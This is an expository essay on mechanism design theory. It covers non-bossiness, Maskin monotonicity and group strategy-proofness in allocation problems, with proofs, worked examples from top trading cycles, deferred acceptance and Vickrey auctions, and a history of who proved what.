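*Non-bossiness* (Thomson, 2014) describes an example that violates non-bossiness. Three agents face a stock of divisible goods, and a designer sorts agent 1's possible preferences into two classes. If her reported preferences are in the first class, agent 2 receives everything; otherwise, agent 3 does. Nobody can gain by lying alone, since agent 1 never gets anything and the other two agents' reports have no effect.

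Every voting rule is non-bossy because all voters share the same outcome, so a voter cannot change the others' outcome without changing her own. Mechanisms that divide two objects between two agents are also non-bossy, since the object one agent receives determines what is left for the other. A mechanism can be bossy only if there is a third agent or a spare object.

Non-bossiness and individual monotonicity are together equivalent to Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a mechanism has both properties and one agent's ranking undergoes a monotonic transformation. She keeps her object by individual monotonicity, so everyone else keeps theirs by non-bossiness. The same argument applies to each agent in turn, so the allocation stays the same when several rankings change. Conversely, a Maskin monotonic mechanism must be non-bossy. If two reports give an agent the same object, a third report that ranks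 this object first is a monotonic transformation of both, so all three reports lead to the same allocation.

Mizukami and Wakayama (2007), in *The Relation between Non-Bossiness and Monotonicity*, prove this decomposition for a broad class of preference domains that includes some economies with divisible or public goods. They use the domain's richness only to show that Maskin monotonicity implies non-bossiness, because that step needs a suitable third preference in the domain.

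Individual monotonicity and non-bossiness do not imply each other. Thomson reports that immediate acceptance is non-bossy, so it fails Maskin monotonicity only because it fails individual monotonicity. The mechanisms below are individually monotonic but bossy.

### A mechanism that lets agent 1 do favours

Three agents share out the objects a, b and c. Agent 1 takes her favourite. If she ranks the other two objects in alphabetical order, agent 2 picks next, and otherwise agent 3 does. The last agent gets what is left. In the table, agent 1's true ranking is a, c, b, so agent 3 picks second if everyone is honest.

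| Agent | True ranking | Outcome if all are honest | Outcome if agent 1 reports a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | a | a |
| 2 | b, c, a | c | b |
| 3 | a, b, c | b | c |

No single agent can gain by lying. Agent 1 already gets her favourite object. Agents 2 and 3 cannot affect the picking order, and an honest report gets each of them the best object available when they pick. The mechanism is also Pareto efficient, because at every profile its outcome is that of a serial dictatorship in some order.

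It is even weakly group strategy-proof. A coalition in which every member strictly gains cannot include agent 1. If she is not in the coalition, the order of choice is fixed. Whoever picks second already gets the better of the two remaining objects by her own ranking, and the last agent has no choice.

But agent 1 is bossy. When she swaps b and c in her report, she still gets a, while agents 2 and 3 exchange objects. The swap is a monotonic transformation for her, because a stays on top, so the mechanism is not Maskin monotonic. It is not group strategy-proof either, since agents 1 and 2 can manipulate it together to move agent 2 from her second choice to her first without hurting agent 1.

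At 108 of the 216 profiles, agents 2 and 3 agree on which of the two remaining objects is better. At each of these, agent 1 can help whichever of them picks last by reversing her two lower choices.

A sequential dictatorship can look similar but be non-bossy. Suppose agent 2 picks second if agent 1 takes a, and agent 3 picks second if agent 1 takes b or c. Agent 1 can still change the order, but only by taking a different object. In the bossy mechanism, the order depends on how she ranks objects she doesn't take.

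Takamiya's mechanism, in which agent 1's ranking determines everyone's object, is bossier than the mechanism in the table. Unlike that mechanism, it can be wasteful. It allows a favour at 162 of the 216 profiles, and the exceptions are those where agents 2 and 3 each prefer their own object to the other's.

Another of Takamiya's mechanisms is strategy-proof, yet a coalition can misreport so that every member strictly gains. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 own a, b, c and d respectively. The mechanism uses top trading cycles to find how agents 1 and 2 would trade a and b, then gives agent 3 the object agent 1 would have received and agent 4 the object agent 2 would have received. In the same way, the trade agents 3 and 4 would make determines how agents 1 and 2 divide c and d. No agent's report affects her own object, so no agent can gain by lying alone.

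Suppose all four agents prefer to keep their own object in the paper trade. Then nobody swaps, and agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 receive c, d, a and b. Suppose also that agent 1 prefers d to c, agent 2 prefers c to d, agent 3 prefers b to a, and agent 4 prefers a to b. If all four pretend to want a swap, each pair's paper trade goes through and gives the members of the other pair the objects they prefer.

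### Whether bossiness is a fault

Thomson reviews the justifications for non-bossiness and argues that the condition has little to do with bossy behaviour as people usually understand it, although the name makes bossiness sound objectionable. Agents in these models care only about their own assignments, so they get no satisfaction from changing those of others. The bossy agent in Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's example receives nothing, while a dictatorship is non-bossy.

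Collusion is a better reason for concern. If agent 1 can help agent 2 without making herself worse off, agent 2 has an incentive to ask and perhaps to offer something in return. In 1983, Ritz called a related condition non-corruptibility. Thomson observes that such a deal is particularly safe when the mechanism is strategy-proof, because the agent who lies receives the same assignment either way and the agent who benefits can report the truth.

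Thomson doubts, however, that anyone worried about collusion should stop at non-bossiness. Two agents willing to make such a deal might also lie together, which is a reason to require pairwise strategy-proofness. If they can pay each other, one might even accept a worse assignment in return for compensation. Schummer (2000) proposed bribe-proofness to rule out such deals. Thomson concludes that where strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply group strategy-proofness, it is cleaner to require group strategy-proofness directly. Where they do not imply it, non-bossiness may exclude good rules without giving much extra protection. Pápai (2000) proved that the implication holds when each agent receives one object and has strict preferences.

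Mizukami and Wakayama object that requiring both strategy-proofness and non-bossiness is too demanding. Together, the two conditions often rule out all coalitional manipulation, including agreements that would collapse because a member could do better by breaking her promise. They argue that a mechanism need not guard against such agreements unless agents can sign binding contracts.

This objection has little force when each agent receives one object and has strict preferences. Suppose a mechanism is strategy-proof but bossy, so some agent has two reports that give her the same object but give another agent different objects. The other agent prefers one of these two outcomes. If the first agent's true ranking leads to the other outcome, she can do the second agent a favour by lying. She cannot do better by backing out, since the truth would give her the same object and no other lie would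 give her a better one. The second agent is already reporting the truth, which is her best reply. By Pápai's result, any strategy-proof mechanism that a group can manipulate is bossy, so it also allows favours of this kind, which need no contract. They do need goodwill, because the agent who lies gets the same object either way.

Other arguments for non-bossiness appeal to solidarity. If one person's preferences change through no merit or fault of the others, one might want the others all to weakly gain or all to weakly lose. For an efficient mechanism with strict preferences, this implies non-bossiness. Suppose that the agent whose preferences change keeps her object, so the others divide the same objects as before. If some of them gained and none lost, the old allocation would have been inefficient, and if some lost and none gained, the new one would be. So nobody's object can change. The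 mechanism in the table violates solidarity, because agent 1's swap helps agent 2 and hurts agent 3. Thomson replies that someone who values solidarity should want it in general, and not only when a single agent's preferences change and her assignment stays the same.

He makes a similar reply about consistency, which requires that if an agent leaves with her object and the mechanism runs again for the others, they get the same objects as before. Consistency implies non-bossiness, since the others face the same remaining problem whichever report got her that object. But consistency applies in many situations where non-bossiness does not.

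Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein preferred non-bossy mechanisms for a different reason. They considered them simpler because, in many economies with divisible goods, the allocation such a mechanism chooses depends only on the rates at which people would trade small amounts of one good for another at that allocation. Thomson shows that simplicity in this sense neither implies non-bossiness nor follows from it. It also has no counterpart in the assignment of indivisible objects, because people can't trade small amounts of them.

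Requiring non-bossiness also excludes some attractive rules. In the Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10, 8 and 5, the winner pays 8. If the second bidder lowers her bid to 6, the winner pays 6, while the second bidder still gets nothing and pays nothing. The auction is therefore bossy, although it is strategy-proof and, as Thomson notes, the only rule that meets each of several sets of uncontroversial requirements. Deferred acceptance, the main alternative to immediate acceptance in school choice, is also strategy-proof and bossy. Thomson adds that bossiness can be a reasonable response to scarcity. When one person's tastes change, some goods become more sought after, which may justify changing what others receive even if her own assignment should stay the same.

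Mizukami and Wakayama nevertheless find a reason to value non-bossiness in itself. A designer can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is Maskin monotonic, and on the domains they study every Maskin monotonic rule is non-bossy. A designer therefore cannot implement a bossy rule in Nash equilibrium on these domains, whether or not agents can sign contracts. Thomson accepts the connection but knows of no weaker kind of implementation for which non-bossiness would help without Maskin monotonicity.

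He sees the main value of non-bossiness as technical. It gives structure to classes of rules that are otherwise too complicated to describe, and because so many other properties imply it, a rule that violates it fails all of them too. He also notes that nobody had made describing all the non-bossy rules in any model a primary aim, which suggests that economists do not consider the condition worth studying for its own sake.

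## The equivalence theorem and its proof

When agents care only about their own objects, a mechanism that is strategy-proof and non-bossy is also Maskin monotonic, and no group can manipulate it. Strategy-proofness alone does not guarantee Maskin monotonicity. The theorem connecting these properties has a short proof, and each step depends on a particular assumption about preferences.

### The statement

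Let $f$ be a mechanism. Under the premises below, three statements are equivalent:

- $f$ is group strategy-proof.
- $f$ is Maskin monotonic.
- $f$ is strategy-proof and non-bossy.

The premises are:

- *Single outcome.* The mechanism returns exactly one allocation at every profile and does not draw lots.
- *Private interest.* An agent is indifferent between any two allocations that give her the same object.
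- *Strictness.* She is never indifferent between two allocations that give her different objects.
- *Full domain.* Each agent may have, and may report, any strict ranking of the objects, whatever rankings the others have.

The theorem concerns the strong form of group strategy-proofness, under which no coalition can misreport its preferences so that at least one member gains and none loses. The number of agents must be finite.

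The theorem does not require agents to own anything at the outset or the mechanism to be efficient, though both are true in the housing example. A mechanism that ignores all reports and always returns the same allocation has all three properties.

The theorem also places no restriction on which allocations are feasible. Root and Ahn give the example of an economics department and a business school that recruit from the same pool of candidates. For budgetary reasons, the provost does not want both to hire a senior candidate, so some pairs of hires are impossible even when the two want different people. The theorem applies if each cares only about its own hire and could have any strict ranking of the candidates.

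### From group strategy-proofness to Maskin monotonicity

We need only consider a change in one agent's ranking, since the others can then change theirs one at a time. Suppose $f$ is group strategy-proof and chooses $x$ at the profile $R$, but chooses a different allocation $y$ when agent $i$ replaces $R_i$ with $R'_i$, a monotonic transformation at $x_i$. The table shows that somebody can then manipulate the mechanism. Agent $j$ is any other agent whose object changes, and she reports truthfully throughout.

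| Effect of replacing $R_i$ with $R'_i$ | Agent $i$'s true ranking | Who manipulates | Agent $i$'s false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ gets an object that is above $x_i$ in $R_i$ | $R_i$ | $i$ alone | $R'_i$ |
| $i$ gets an object that is below $x_i$ in $R_i$ | $R'_i$ | $i$ alone | $R_i$ |
| $i$ keeps $x_i$, and $j$ prefers her new object | $R_i$ | $i$ and $j$ | $R'_i$ |
| $i$ keeps $x_i$, and $j$ prefers her old object | $R'_i$ | $i$ and $j$ | $R_i$ |

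If agent $i$'s own object changes, she can manipulate alone, as a voter can in Muller and Satterthwaite's proof. Because her preferences are strict, she prefers one of the two objects to the other.

If agent $i$ keeps her object, some other agent $j$ must get a different one, since $y$ differs from $x$. Preferences are strict, so $j$ prefers one of her two objects to the other. Agent $i$ cares only about her own object, so she is indifferent and can choose whichever report suits $j$. Agent 1 is in this position in the earlier mechanism that lets her do favours, where she can always lie by reversing her true ranking of her two lower choices.

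All four cases contradict group strategy-proofness, so the allocation cannot change. When agent $i$ keeps her object, the proof does not use the assumption that $R'_i$ is a monotonic transformation. It therefore also shows that a group strategy-proof mechanism is non-bossy, meaning that an agent cannot change anyone else's object by changing her report unless her own object also changes.

Takamiya gave a version of this proof for housing markets, in which agent $i$ forms a coalition with everyone who prefers the new allocation, or with everyone who prefers the old one. *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores* (Takamiya 2003) gives a general version that uses only one such partner, which is enough because the strong form requires only one member to gain. This half of the theorem therefore needs protection only against manipulation by single agents and pairs.

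### From Maskin monotonicity to group strategy-proofness

Suppose that $f$ is Maskin monotonic but that a coalition $S$ can manipulate it. The mechanism chooses $x$ under the honest reports $R$, and $y$ if the members of $S$ report $R'_S$ instead. At least one member of $S$ is better off under $y$, and none is worse off. Because preferences are strict, a member who does not gain must receive the same object in both allocations. The coalition therefore consists of *gainers*, who truly prefer $y_i$ to $x_i$, and perhaps some *helpers*, for whom $y_i = x_i$.

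The proof constructs a third profile, in which agents outside the coalition keep their rankings and the members of $S$ have the following ones:

$$R^*_i:\quad y_i,\ x_i,\ \text{then everything else in any order} \qquad \text{(gainers)}$$

$$R^*_i:\quad x_i,\ \text{then everything else in any order} \qquad \text{(helpers)}$$

The third profile is a monotonic transformation of the honest profile at $x$. For a gainer, only $y_i$ is above $x_i$ in the new ranking, and it was above $x_i$ in her true ranking too. For a helper, nothing is above $x_i$. By Maskin monotonicity,

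$$f(R^*_S, R_{-S}) = x.$$

The third profile is also a monotonic transformation, at $y$, of the profile with the false reports, since every member of $S$ now ranks $y_i$ first. By Maskin monotonicity again,

$$f(R^*_S, R_{-S}) = y.$$

At least one agent gains, so $x$ and $y$ differ. This is a contradiction, because $f$ returns a single allocation at each profile. Hence no coalition can manipulate $f$.

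With a coalition of one, this construction shows that a Maskin monotonic voting rule is strategy-proof. With a larger coalition, several rankings change together, and the coalition's lie may also give outsiders different objects, which they may like or dislike. The proof doesn't depend on outsiders' preferences, because their rankings are the same in all three profiles and Maskin monotonicity fixes everyone's assignment at once.

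The third ranking can take other forms. Root and Ahn take each member's true ranking and move only the object she receives under the lie to the top. Sandholtz and Tai do the same in their proof for top trading cycles. If that object was already above $x_i$, moving it up leaves everything below $x_i$ where it was. If it is $x_i$ itself, moving it up is a monotonic transformation by definition. The two comparisons therefore work as before.

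### Three mechanisms at the third profile

In the earlier immediate acceptance example, student 2 gets c by telling the truth and b by lying, so her third ranking is b, c, a.

| Student 2's report | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true) | a | c | b |
| b, a, c (false) | a | b | c |
| b, c, a (third) | a | b | c |

When student 2 reports b, c, a, c has risen from last place in her true ranking to second, with only b above it, so Maskin monotonicity requires her to get c. Compared with her lie, b is still first, so Maskin monotonicity also requires her to get b. Immediate acceptance gives her b, because she applies there in the first step and has priority over student 3. This violates the first requirement.

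Root and Ahn's construction would form student 2's third ranking by moving b to the top of a, b, c. This gives b, a, c, which is the false ranking student 2 reports, so showing the violation requires no further profile.

Either comparison can fail when the coalition includes a helper. In the earlier mechanism where agent 1 does favours, she helps agent 2 by reporting a, b, c instead of her true ranking a, c, b. Agent 2 gains from the lie, and her third ranking, b, c, a, is the same as her true one. Agent 1 only helps, so her third ranking just has to begin with a. If it continues with b, the mechanism returns the allocation from the lie, and the comparison with the truth fails. If it continues with c, the mechanism returns the honest allocation, and the comparison with the lie fails.

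In Takamiya's mechanism with four agents, where each pair's trade on paper decides what the other pair receives, every member of the coalition gains. Honest reports give agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 the objects c, d, a and b, and the joint lie gives them d, c, b and a. The third rankings begin as follows:

- agent 1: d, c
- agent 2: c, d
- agent 3: b, a
- agent 4: a, b

The construction does not fix how each agent ranks her other two objects, her own and her partner's, and her paper trade depends on that ranking. If all four agents rank their own object above their partner's, nobody trades on paper and the honest allocation results. If all four rank their partner's object above their own, the result is the allocation that the lie produces. Under a Maskin monotonic mechanism, reordering the objects that an agent ranks below the one she receives could not change the allocation.

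### The route through non-bossiness

Root and Ahn characterize strategy-proofness in terms of menus, using a lemma that Salvador Barberà published in 1983. Given the others' reports, agent $i$'s *menu* is the set of objects she can obtain by varying her own report. A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when every agent always receives her favourite object on her menu. If she received anything else, she could lie to get her favourite. If she always receives her favourite, no lie helps, because her report does not affect the menu.

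Under top trading cycles, at the profile where agents 1 and 2 swap a and b, agent 3's menu contains only c. Agent 1's menu contains all three objects, since she can also keep a or get c by joining a three-agent cycle. In the immediate acceptance example, student 2's menu is b and c. She gets c when she reports truthfully, although she prefers b, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

We can use menus to show that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply Maskin monotonicity. Suppose that $f$ chooses $x$ at $R$, and that agent 1's new ranking is a monotonic transformation at $x_1$. Her menu depends only on the others' reports, so it does not change. Nothing on it was better than $x_1$ under her old ranking, so nothing on it is better under the new one. She therefore keeps $x_1$, and by non-bossiness everyone else keeps their object too.

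The same argument applies to each of the other agents in turn, so the allocation is still $x$ when everyone has her new ranking.

For the converse, the coalition construction with a single gainer shows that a Maskin monotonic mechanism is strategy-proof. It is also non-bossy, by the earlier argument that compares two reports giving agent $i$ the same object $x_i$ with a third that lifts this object to the top:

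$$R^{\uparrow}_i:\quad x_i,\ \text{then everything else in any order.}$$

This is the ranking that the coalition construction gives to a helper. A bossy agent acting alone is a helper without a gainer.

Root and Ahn prove the theorem with a cycle of three implications. Group strategy-proofness implies strategy-proofness and non-bossiness, those two together imply Maskin monotonicity, and Maskin monotonicity implies group strategy-proofness. The lifting argument is therefore not strictly necessary, but it shows that Maskin monotonicity needs only one possible ranking with the agent's object at the top to exclude bossiness. Takamiya proved the implications separately.

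### What the full domain contributes

The proofs that start from group strategy-proofness, or from strategy-proofness and non-bossiness, use only rankings that are already given. They need strict preferences and private interest, but they still work when only some strict rankings are possible, provided that each agent's possible rankings do not depend on the others'. The proofs that start from Maskin monotonicity use a new ranking, such as $R^*_i$ or $R^{\uparrow}_i$, which the full domain guarantees is available. If only a few rankings are possible, few of them may be monotonic transformations of each other, and Maskin monotonicity then restricts a mechanism very little.

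Takamiya (2006), in *Domains of social choice functions …*, gives a separate sufficient condition on the domain for each direction of the equivalence.

Group strategy-proofness implies Maskin monotonicity if two conditions hold. First, whether an agent is indifferent between two outcomes must be the same under all her possible preferences. Second, for any two different outcomes, at least one agent must prefer one to the other. Allocation problems with strict preferences meet both conditions, because two different allocations always give at least one agent different objects.

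Maskin monotonicity implies group strategy-proofness if the domain always contains a suitable mixture of true and false preferences. Whenever a coalition weakly prefers $y$ to $x$, with at least one member strictly preferring it, the domain must contain preferences for its members in which $x$ has not fallen relative to their true preferences and $y$ has not fallen relative to their false ones. The third profile consists of these preferences. The domain therefore need not contain every strict ranking, only enough of them to build such mixtures.

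Takamiya then describes domains that meet both conditions, which he calls essentially strict. Each agent sorts the outcomes into classes, is indifferent within a class, and may rank the classes in any strict order. No two outcomes may be in the same class for every agent. In an election, each class contains one candidate. With three agents and three objects, there are six allocations, and each agent sorts them into three classes of two, according to the object she receives. One theorem thus covers both elections and allocation problems, although only voters can rank the outcomes in any strict order.

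This generality also explains why feasibility does not matter. The proof constructs new rankings but uses only the allocations $x$ and $y$, which the mechanism has already returned. It therefore doesn't need to check that an allocation is permitted, as many efficiency arguments must after exchanging two people's objects. For the same reason, the theorem still holds when people may go without an object. Feng and Coreno treat being unassigned as an additional option that any number of people can have, and note that the equivalence applies unchanged.

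### Using the theorem in other proofs

Maskin monotonicity is often easier to establish than group strategy-proofness because it involves neither lies nor coalitions. Takamiya (2003) uses this to study the *core*, the set of allocations for which no coalition can redistribute its members' endowments so that at least one member gains and none loses.

Suppose that the core contains exactly one allocation at every profile, and that a mechanism always chooses it. Let $x$ be the choice at $R$, and let everyone's ranking undergo a monotonic transformation at $x$. If some coalition could now improve on $x$, each member $i$ would receive either $x_i$ or an object she now ranks above it. She also ranked any such object above $x_i$ at $R$, so the coalition could already have improved on $x$ at $R$, which is impossible because $x$ was in the core. So $x$ is still in the core, and since the core contains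 nothing else, the mechanism still chooses it. The mechanism is therefore Maskin monotonic and, by the theorem, group strategy-proof.

Alvin Roth and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1977 that a housing market with strict preferences has exactly one allocation in this core, and top trading cycles finds it. Bird's result that no coalition can manipulate top trading cycles follows without any analysis of who leaves in which cycle, the step where Bird's proof went wrong.

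Feng and Coreno use the theorem in the other direction, going from incentives to a conclusion about efficiency. They study a condition called *pairwise tie-breaking*. When two agents report the same ranking, which of them gets the better of their two objects may depend on other agents' reports, but not on the ranking they share. They prove that if a strategy-proof and non-bossy mechanism meets this condition, no two agents would both gain by swapping their objects.

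By the theorem, such a mechanism is Maskin monotonic. Suppose that agent 1 has a and agent 2 has b, and that each prefers the other's object. Let agent 1 rank b first and a second, and let agent 2 rank a first and b second. These are monotonic transformations, so nobody's object changes. From there, two further changes are possible:

- Agent 1 switches to agent 2's ranking, which has a at the top. She already holds a, so the allocation stays the same. Both agents now rank a above b, and agent 1 has the better object.
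- Agent 2 switches to agent 1's ranking instead, which has b at the top. She already holds b, so the allocation stays the same. Both agents now rank b above a, and agent 2 has the better object.

The other agents' reports are the same in both situations, so only the pair's common ranking can have changed who comes out ahead, and pairwise tie-breaking rules that out. This argument would be hard to make using coalitions, because no one benefits from any of these changes of report.

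### Who proved what

Muller and Satterthwaite's 1977 theorem on voting was the model for the work on allocation. Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that if nobody owns anything at the outset, the strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral mechanisms are exactly the serial dictatorships. A mechanism is neutral if renaming the objects changes only the names in the outcome. Takamiya reports that Svensson also pointed out that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply Maskin monotonicity, but did not point out the converse.

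Pápai proved in 2000 that, when each agent receives one object, group strategy-proofness is equivalent to strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together. Takamiya attributes to Svensson the result that these two properties imply Maskin monotonicity, so every group strategy-proof mechanism is Maskin monotonic. These results do not show the converse, that every Maskin monotonic mechanism is group strategy-proof. Takamiya's paper on housing markets, published in 2001, proves both directions.

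His 2003 paper extends the equivalence to a model by Tayfun Sönmez in which agents may own and receive several goods and only some allocations are feasible. The model covers marriage markets as well as housing markets. A footnote traces the result to an unpublished 1999 paper, whose title describes the result as a generalisation of Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem, so the general version is older than the published version for housing markets.

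Root and Ahn state all three equivalences for an arbitrary set of feasible allocations and do not claim priority. They credit Takamiya's 2003 paper with the link between group strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity, which they note already applies to their model. They also credit Samson Alva, who in 2017 independently proved the three-way equivalence for a broad class of preference domains. Their proof is more direct because it assumes the full domain.

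Later papers do not agree on whom to credit:

| Paper | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Takamiya, on housing markets | Svensson for one direction between Maskin monotonicity and the pair of strategy-proofness and non-bossiness |
| Takamiya, 2006 | Svensson and his own papers of 2001 and 2003 for the equivalence in economies with indivisible goods |
| Pycia and Ünver | Pápai for the link with non-bossiness, and Takamiya's 2001 paper for Maskin monotonicity in some of the problems they study |
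| Root and Ahn | Svensson for house allocation, Takamiya's 2001 paper for two-sided matching, and his 2003 paper for the general result |
| Feng and Coreno | Pápai, Takamiya's 2001 paper, Alva, and a 2025 paper by Pycia and Ünver |

Root and Ahn appear to have misdescribed the 2001 paper, which is about housing markets. The paper on two-sided matching is from 2003. Pycia and Ünver's attribution is narrower but accurate. They add that Takamiya's proof extends to their more general setting. This is correct because the proof never uses the fact that the agents own the objects.

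What to credit to Svensson is harder to settle. Takamiya's earlier paper states exactly which implication Svensson had noted, whereas his 2006 paper only lists Svensson among studies that point out the equivalence. The earlier statement is more specific and fits Svensson's main theorem, for which it is useful to know that strategy-proof and non-bossy mechanisms are Maskin monotonic.

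## When every member of the coalition must gain

Every Maskin monotonic mechanism satisfies the strong form of group strategy-proofness, and therefore also the weak form, which forbids only joint lies from which every member of the coalition strictly gains. But a mechanism can satisfy the weak form without being Maskin monotonic. One example is the mechanism in which agent 1 does favours, though nobody would want to use it. Another is deferred acceptance, which many school systems use.

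### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley published the procedure in 1962. Each school has a number of seats and ranks the students in order of priority. *Local Non-Bossiness* (Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez, 2024) describes a version in which each student first applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally accepts its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Each rejected student then applies to the next school on her list, and each school chooses in the same way from its new applicants and the students it already holds. The procedure ends when there are no new applications, and the acceptances become final.

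Suppose schools a, b and c have one seat each. Student 1 ranks b, a, c; student 2 ranks a, b, c; and student 3 ranks a, c, b. School a's priority order is 1, 3, 2, and school b's is 2, 1, 3. School c's order makes no difference.

| Step | Applications | a holds | b holds | c holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to b, 2 and 3 to a | 3 | 1 | nobody | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to b | 3 | 2 | nobody | 1 |
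| 3 | 1 to a | 1 | 2 | nobody | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to c | 1 | 2 | 3 | nobody |

Student 3 gains nothing by applying to a. Her application displaces student 2, who displaces student 1, who then displaces student 3. If student 3 instead reports c as her favourite, every student applies to a different school and the procedure ends after one step. Student 3 still gets c, but student 1 gets b and student 2 gets a, which are their first choices.

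Deferred acceptance is therefore bossy, since student 3 changes what the others receive while keeping her own school. It also violates Maskin monotonicity, because moving c to the top of her ranking is a monotonic transformation at c and should have left the allocation unchanged. Nor is it strongly group strategy-proof, because students 1 and 3 can manipulate it together, with student 1 reporting truthfully.

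However, no coalition can make all its members strictly better off, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981. At this profile, students 2 and 3 can gain only by getting a, so they cannot both gain. If students 1 and 2 lie to get b and a, student 3 still applies to a, which prefers her to student 2. If students 1 and 3 lie to get b and a, student 2 still applies to b, which prefers her to student 1. Nobody can gain alone, because the mechanism is strategy-proof.

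### Stability against non-bossiness

Students 1 and 2 would both like to swap, and the swap would not change student 3's school. But student 3 would then have a legitimate complaint, since she prefers a to her own school and a gives her priority over student 2. An allocation is *stable* if nobody has such a complaint and no student prefers an empty seat, or having no school, to her assignment. Deferred acceptance picks the stable allocation that every student likes best. In the example, the only stable allocation is not Pareto efficient.

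Haluk Ergin showed in 2002 that when each school has one seat, deferred acceptance is inefficient at some preference profile exactly when the priorities contain a cycle, meaning that one school ranks three students $i, j, k$ in that order while another ranks $k$ above $i$. The example has a cycle because a ranks 1, 3, 2 and b ranks 2 above 1. Ergin also proved that for given priorities, deferred acceptance is non-bossy exactly when it is Pareto efficient. Since it is strategy-proof, it satisfies the strong form of group strategy-proofness, and is Maskin monotonic, exactly when the priorities contain no cycle.

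In 2010, Fuhito Kojima proved more generally that no stable mechanism is non-bossy if both students and schools report rankings. Adding a student 4 and a school d to the example shows why. Student 3 and school c rank each other first, and so do student 4 and school d, so every stable allocation pairs them. Student 1 now ranks b, d, a, c. The other rankings are as before, with the newcomers last. Two allocations are stable. In one, student 1 gets b and student 2 gets a, and in the other they swap schools. A stable mechanism must choose one of these allocations.

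- If student 1 gets b and student 2 gets a, student 3 can report a, c, b, d. The only stable allocation then gives a to student 1 and b to student 2, while student 3 still gets c.
- If student 1 gets a and student 2 gets b, school d can report that it prefers student 1 to student 4. Student 1 prefers d to a, so this allocation is no longer stable. The only stable allocation now gives b to student 1 and a to student 2, while school d still gets student 4.

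In both cases, someone changes the others' partners without changing their own.

The argument works only if schools can misreport, but in school choice the priorities are often public and only students report. Duque-Rosas and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Mustafa Afacan and Umut Dur that deferred acceptance with schools making the offers is then non-bossy for students. It is still not strategy-proof for them. Suppose student 3 in the original example truly ranks c first. School a makes an offer to student 1 and school b to student 2, and each student would prefer the other's school. If student 1 declares every school except b unacceptable, c's offer reaches student 3 and a's offer reaches student 2. Student 2 gives up b for a, and student 1 gets b.

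José Alcalde and Barberà proved in 1994 that when students can declare schools unacceptable, student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable and strategy-proof mechanism. So if the priorities contain one of Ergin's cycles, no stable mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof.

### Conditions for the weak form

Some strategy-proof mechanisms fail even the weak form, such as Takamiya's mechanism for four agents, in which each pair's trade on paper decides what the other pair receives. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2016), in *Group Strategy-Proofness in Private Good Economies*, give three conditions under which strategy-proofness implies the weak form. With strict rankings of objects, they amount to the following:

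- *Richness*, a condition on the domain. Take any true ranking, any false ranking and two objects $x_i$ and $y_i$, with $y_i$ truly better. The domain must contain a third ranking in which $y_i$ has not fallen relative to any other object, compared with either the true or the false ranking, and in which the same objects are above $x_i$ as in the true ranking.
- *Joint monotonicity*, a condition on the mechanism. If the rankings of several agents undergo monotonic transformations at their assigned objects, each of them must receive an object that she finds at least as good as before, according to her new ranking.
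- *Respectfulness*, also a condition on the mechanism. If an agent reorders the objects above her own among themselves, and likewise those below it, and keeps her object, nobody else's object may change.

Joint monotonicity is a weak version of Maskin monotonicity, and respectfulness is a weak version of non-bossiness. Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, uses a version of joint monotonicity for pairs and notes that it is strictly weaker than Maskin monotonicity, which requires the outcome to stay the same, not just to get no worse.

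The proof adapts the earlier one by adding a third profile. Suppose honest reports $R$ give $x$, the coalition's lie $R'_S$ gives $y$, and every member truly prefers $y_i$ to $x_i$. Let $R^*_i$ be member $i$'s true ranking with $y_i$ moved to the top, a ranking the full domain contains.

Starting from the honest profile, let the members switch to $R^*_i$ one at a time. Since $y_i$ was already above $x_i$, the same objects are above $x_i$ as before. The member who switches must keep $x_i$, because if she got a different object, she would rank it above $x_i$ both before and after the switch, or below it both times, and could gain by lying in one of the two cases. By respectfulness, nobody else's object changes either, so after all the switches

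$$f(R^*_S, R_{-S}) = x.$$

Now start from the profile with the lies and let all the members switch to $R^*_i$ together. Each has $y_i$ at the top of her new ranking, so joint monotonicity requires

$$f_i(R^*_S, R_{-S}) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

This is a contradiction, since $y_i$ differs from $x_i$.

The proof does not work for a coalition with a helper, who receives the same object whether or not the coalition lies. Moving that object to the top of the helper's ranking puts it above objects the helper had ranked higher, as student 3's lie does, so respectfulness no longer applies.

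Deferred acceptance meets both conditions on the mechanism. If the students' rankings undergo monotonic transformations, the old allocation remains stable, because no student now prefers a school that she didn't prefer to her own before. The mechanism picks the stable allocation that every student likes best, so nobody is worse off, which gives joint monotonicity. For respectfulness, suppose a student reorders the schools above hers among themselves, and those below it. She keeps her school, and the stable allocations that give it to her are the same under both reports. Both outcomes are among these allocations, and the other students weakly prefer each outcome to the other, so the outcomes must be the same. Strategy-proofness therefore implies weak group strategy-proofness here, which proves Dubins and Freedman's result.

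Barberà and colleagues apply one framework to matching, division of a good, cost sharing, house allocation and auctions, including the Vickrey auction, which is bossy in the same way as deferred acceptance.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms extend this auction to several objects. They maximise the sum of reported values and charge each agent for the loss her presence causes the others. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) point out in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* that groups can manipulate these mechanisms even though single agents cannot. Suppose that agent 3 values two objects together at 10 and either one alone at nothing, while agents 1 and 2 each want a different one of the objects and value it at 2. If everyone reports honestly, agent 3 gets both objects and pays 4. If agents 1 and 2 both claim a value of 10, each gets the object she wants and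 pays nothing, because the other's claim alone matches agent 3's.

The domain in this example is not rich, because the third preference would have to belong to someone who would pay at most 2 to get an object but demand at least 10 to give it up. Those two amounts must be equal if a person's utility is the sum of her value for the object and her money. Tierney proves that when agents can receive packages of objects, every rule that maximises total value and pays nothing to agents who get no object can be manipulated by a pair in which both members gain.

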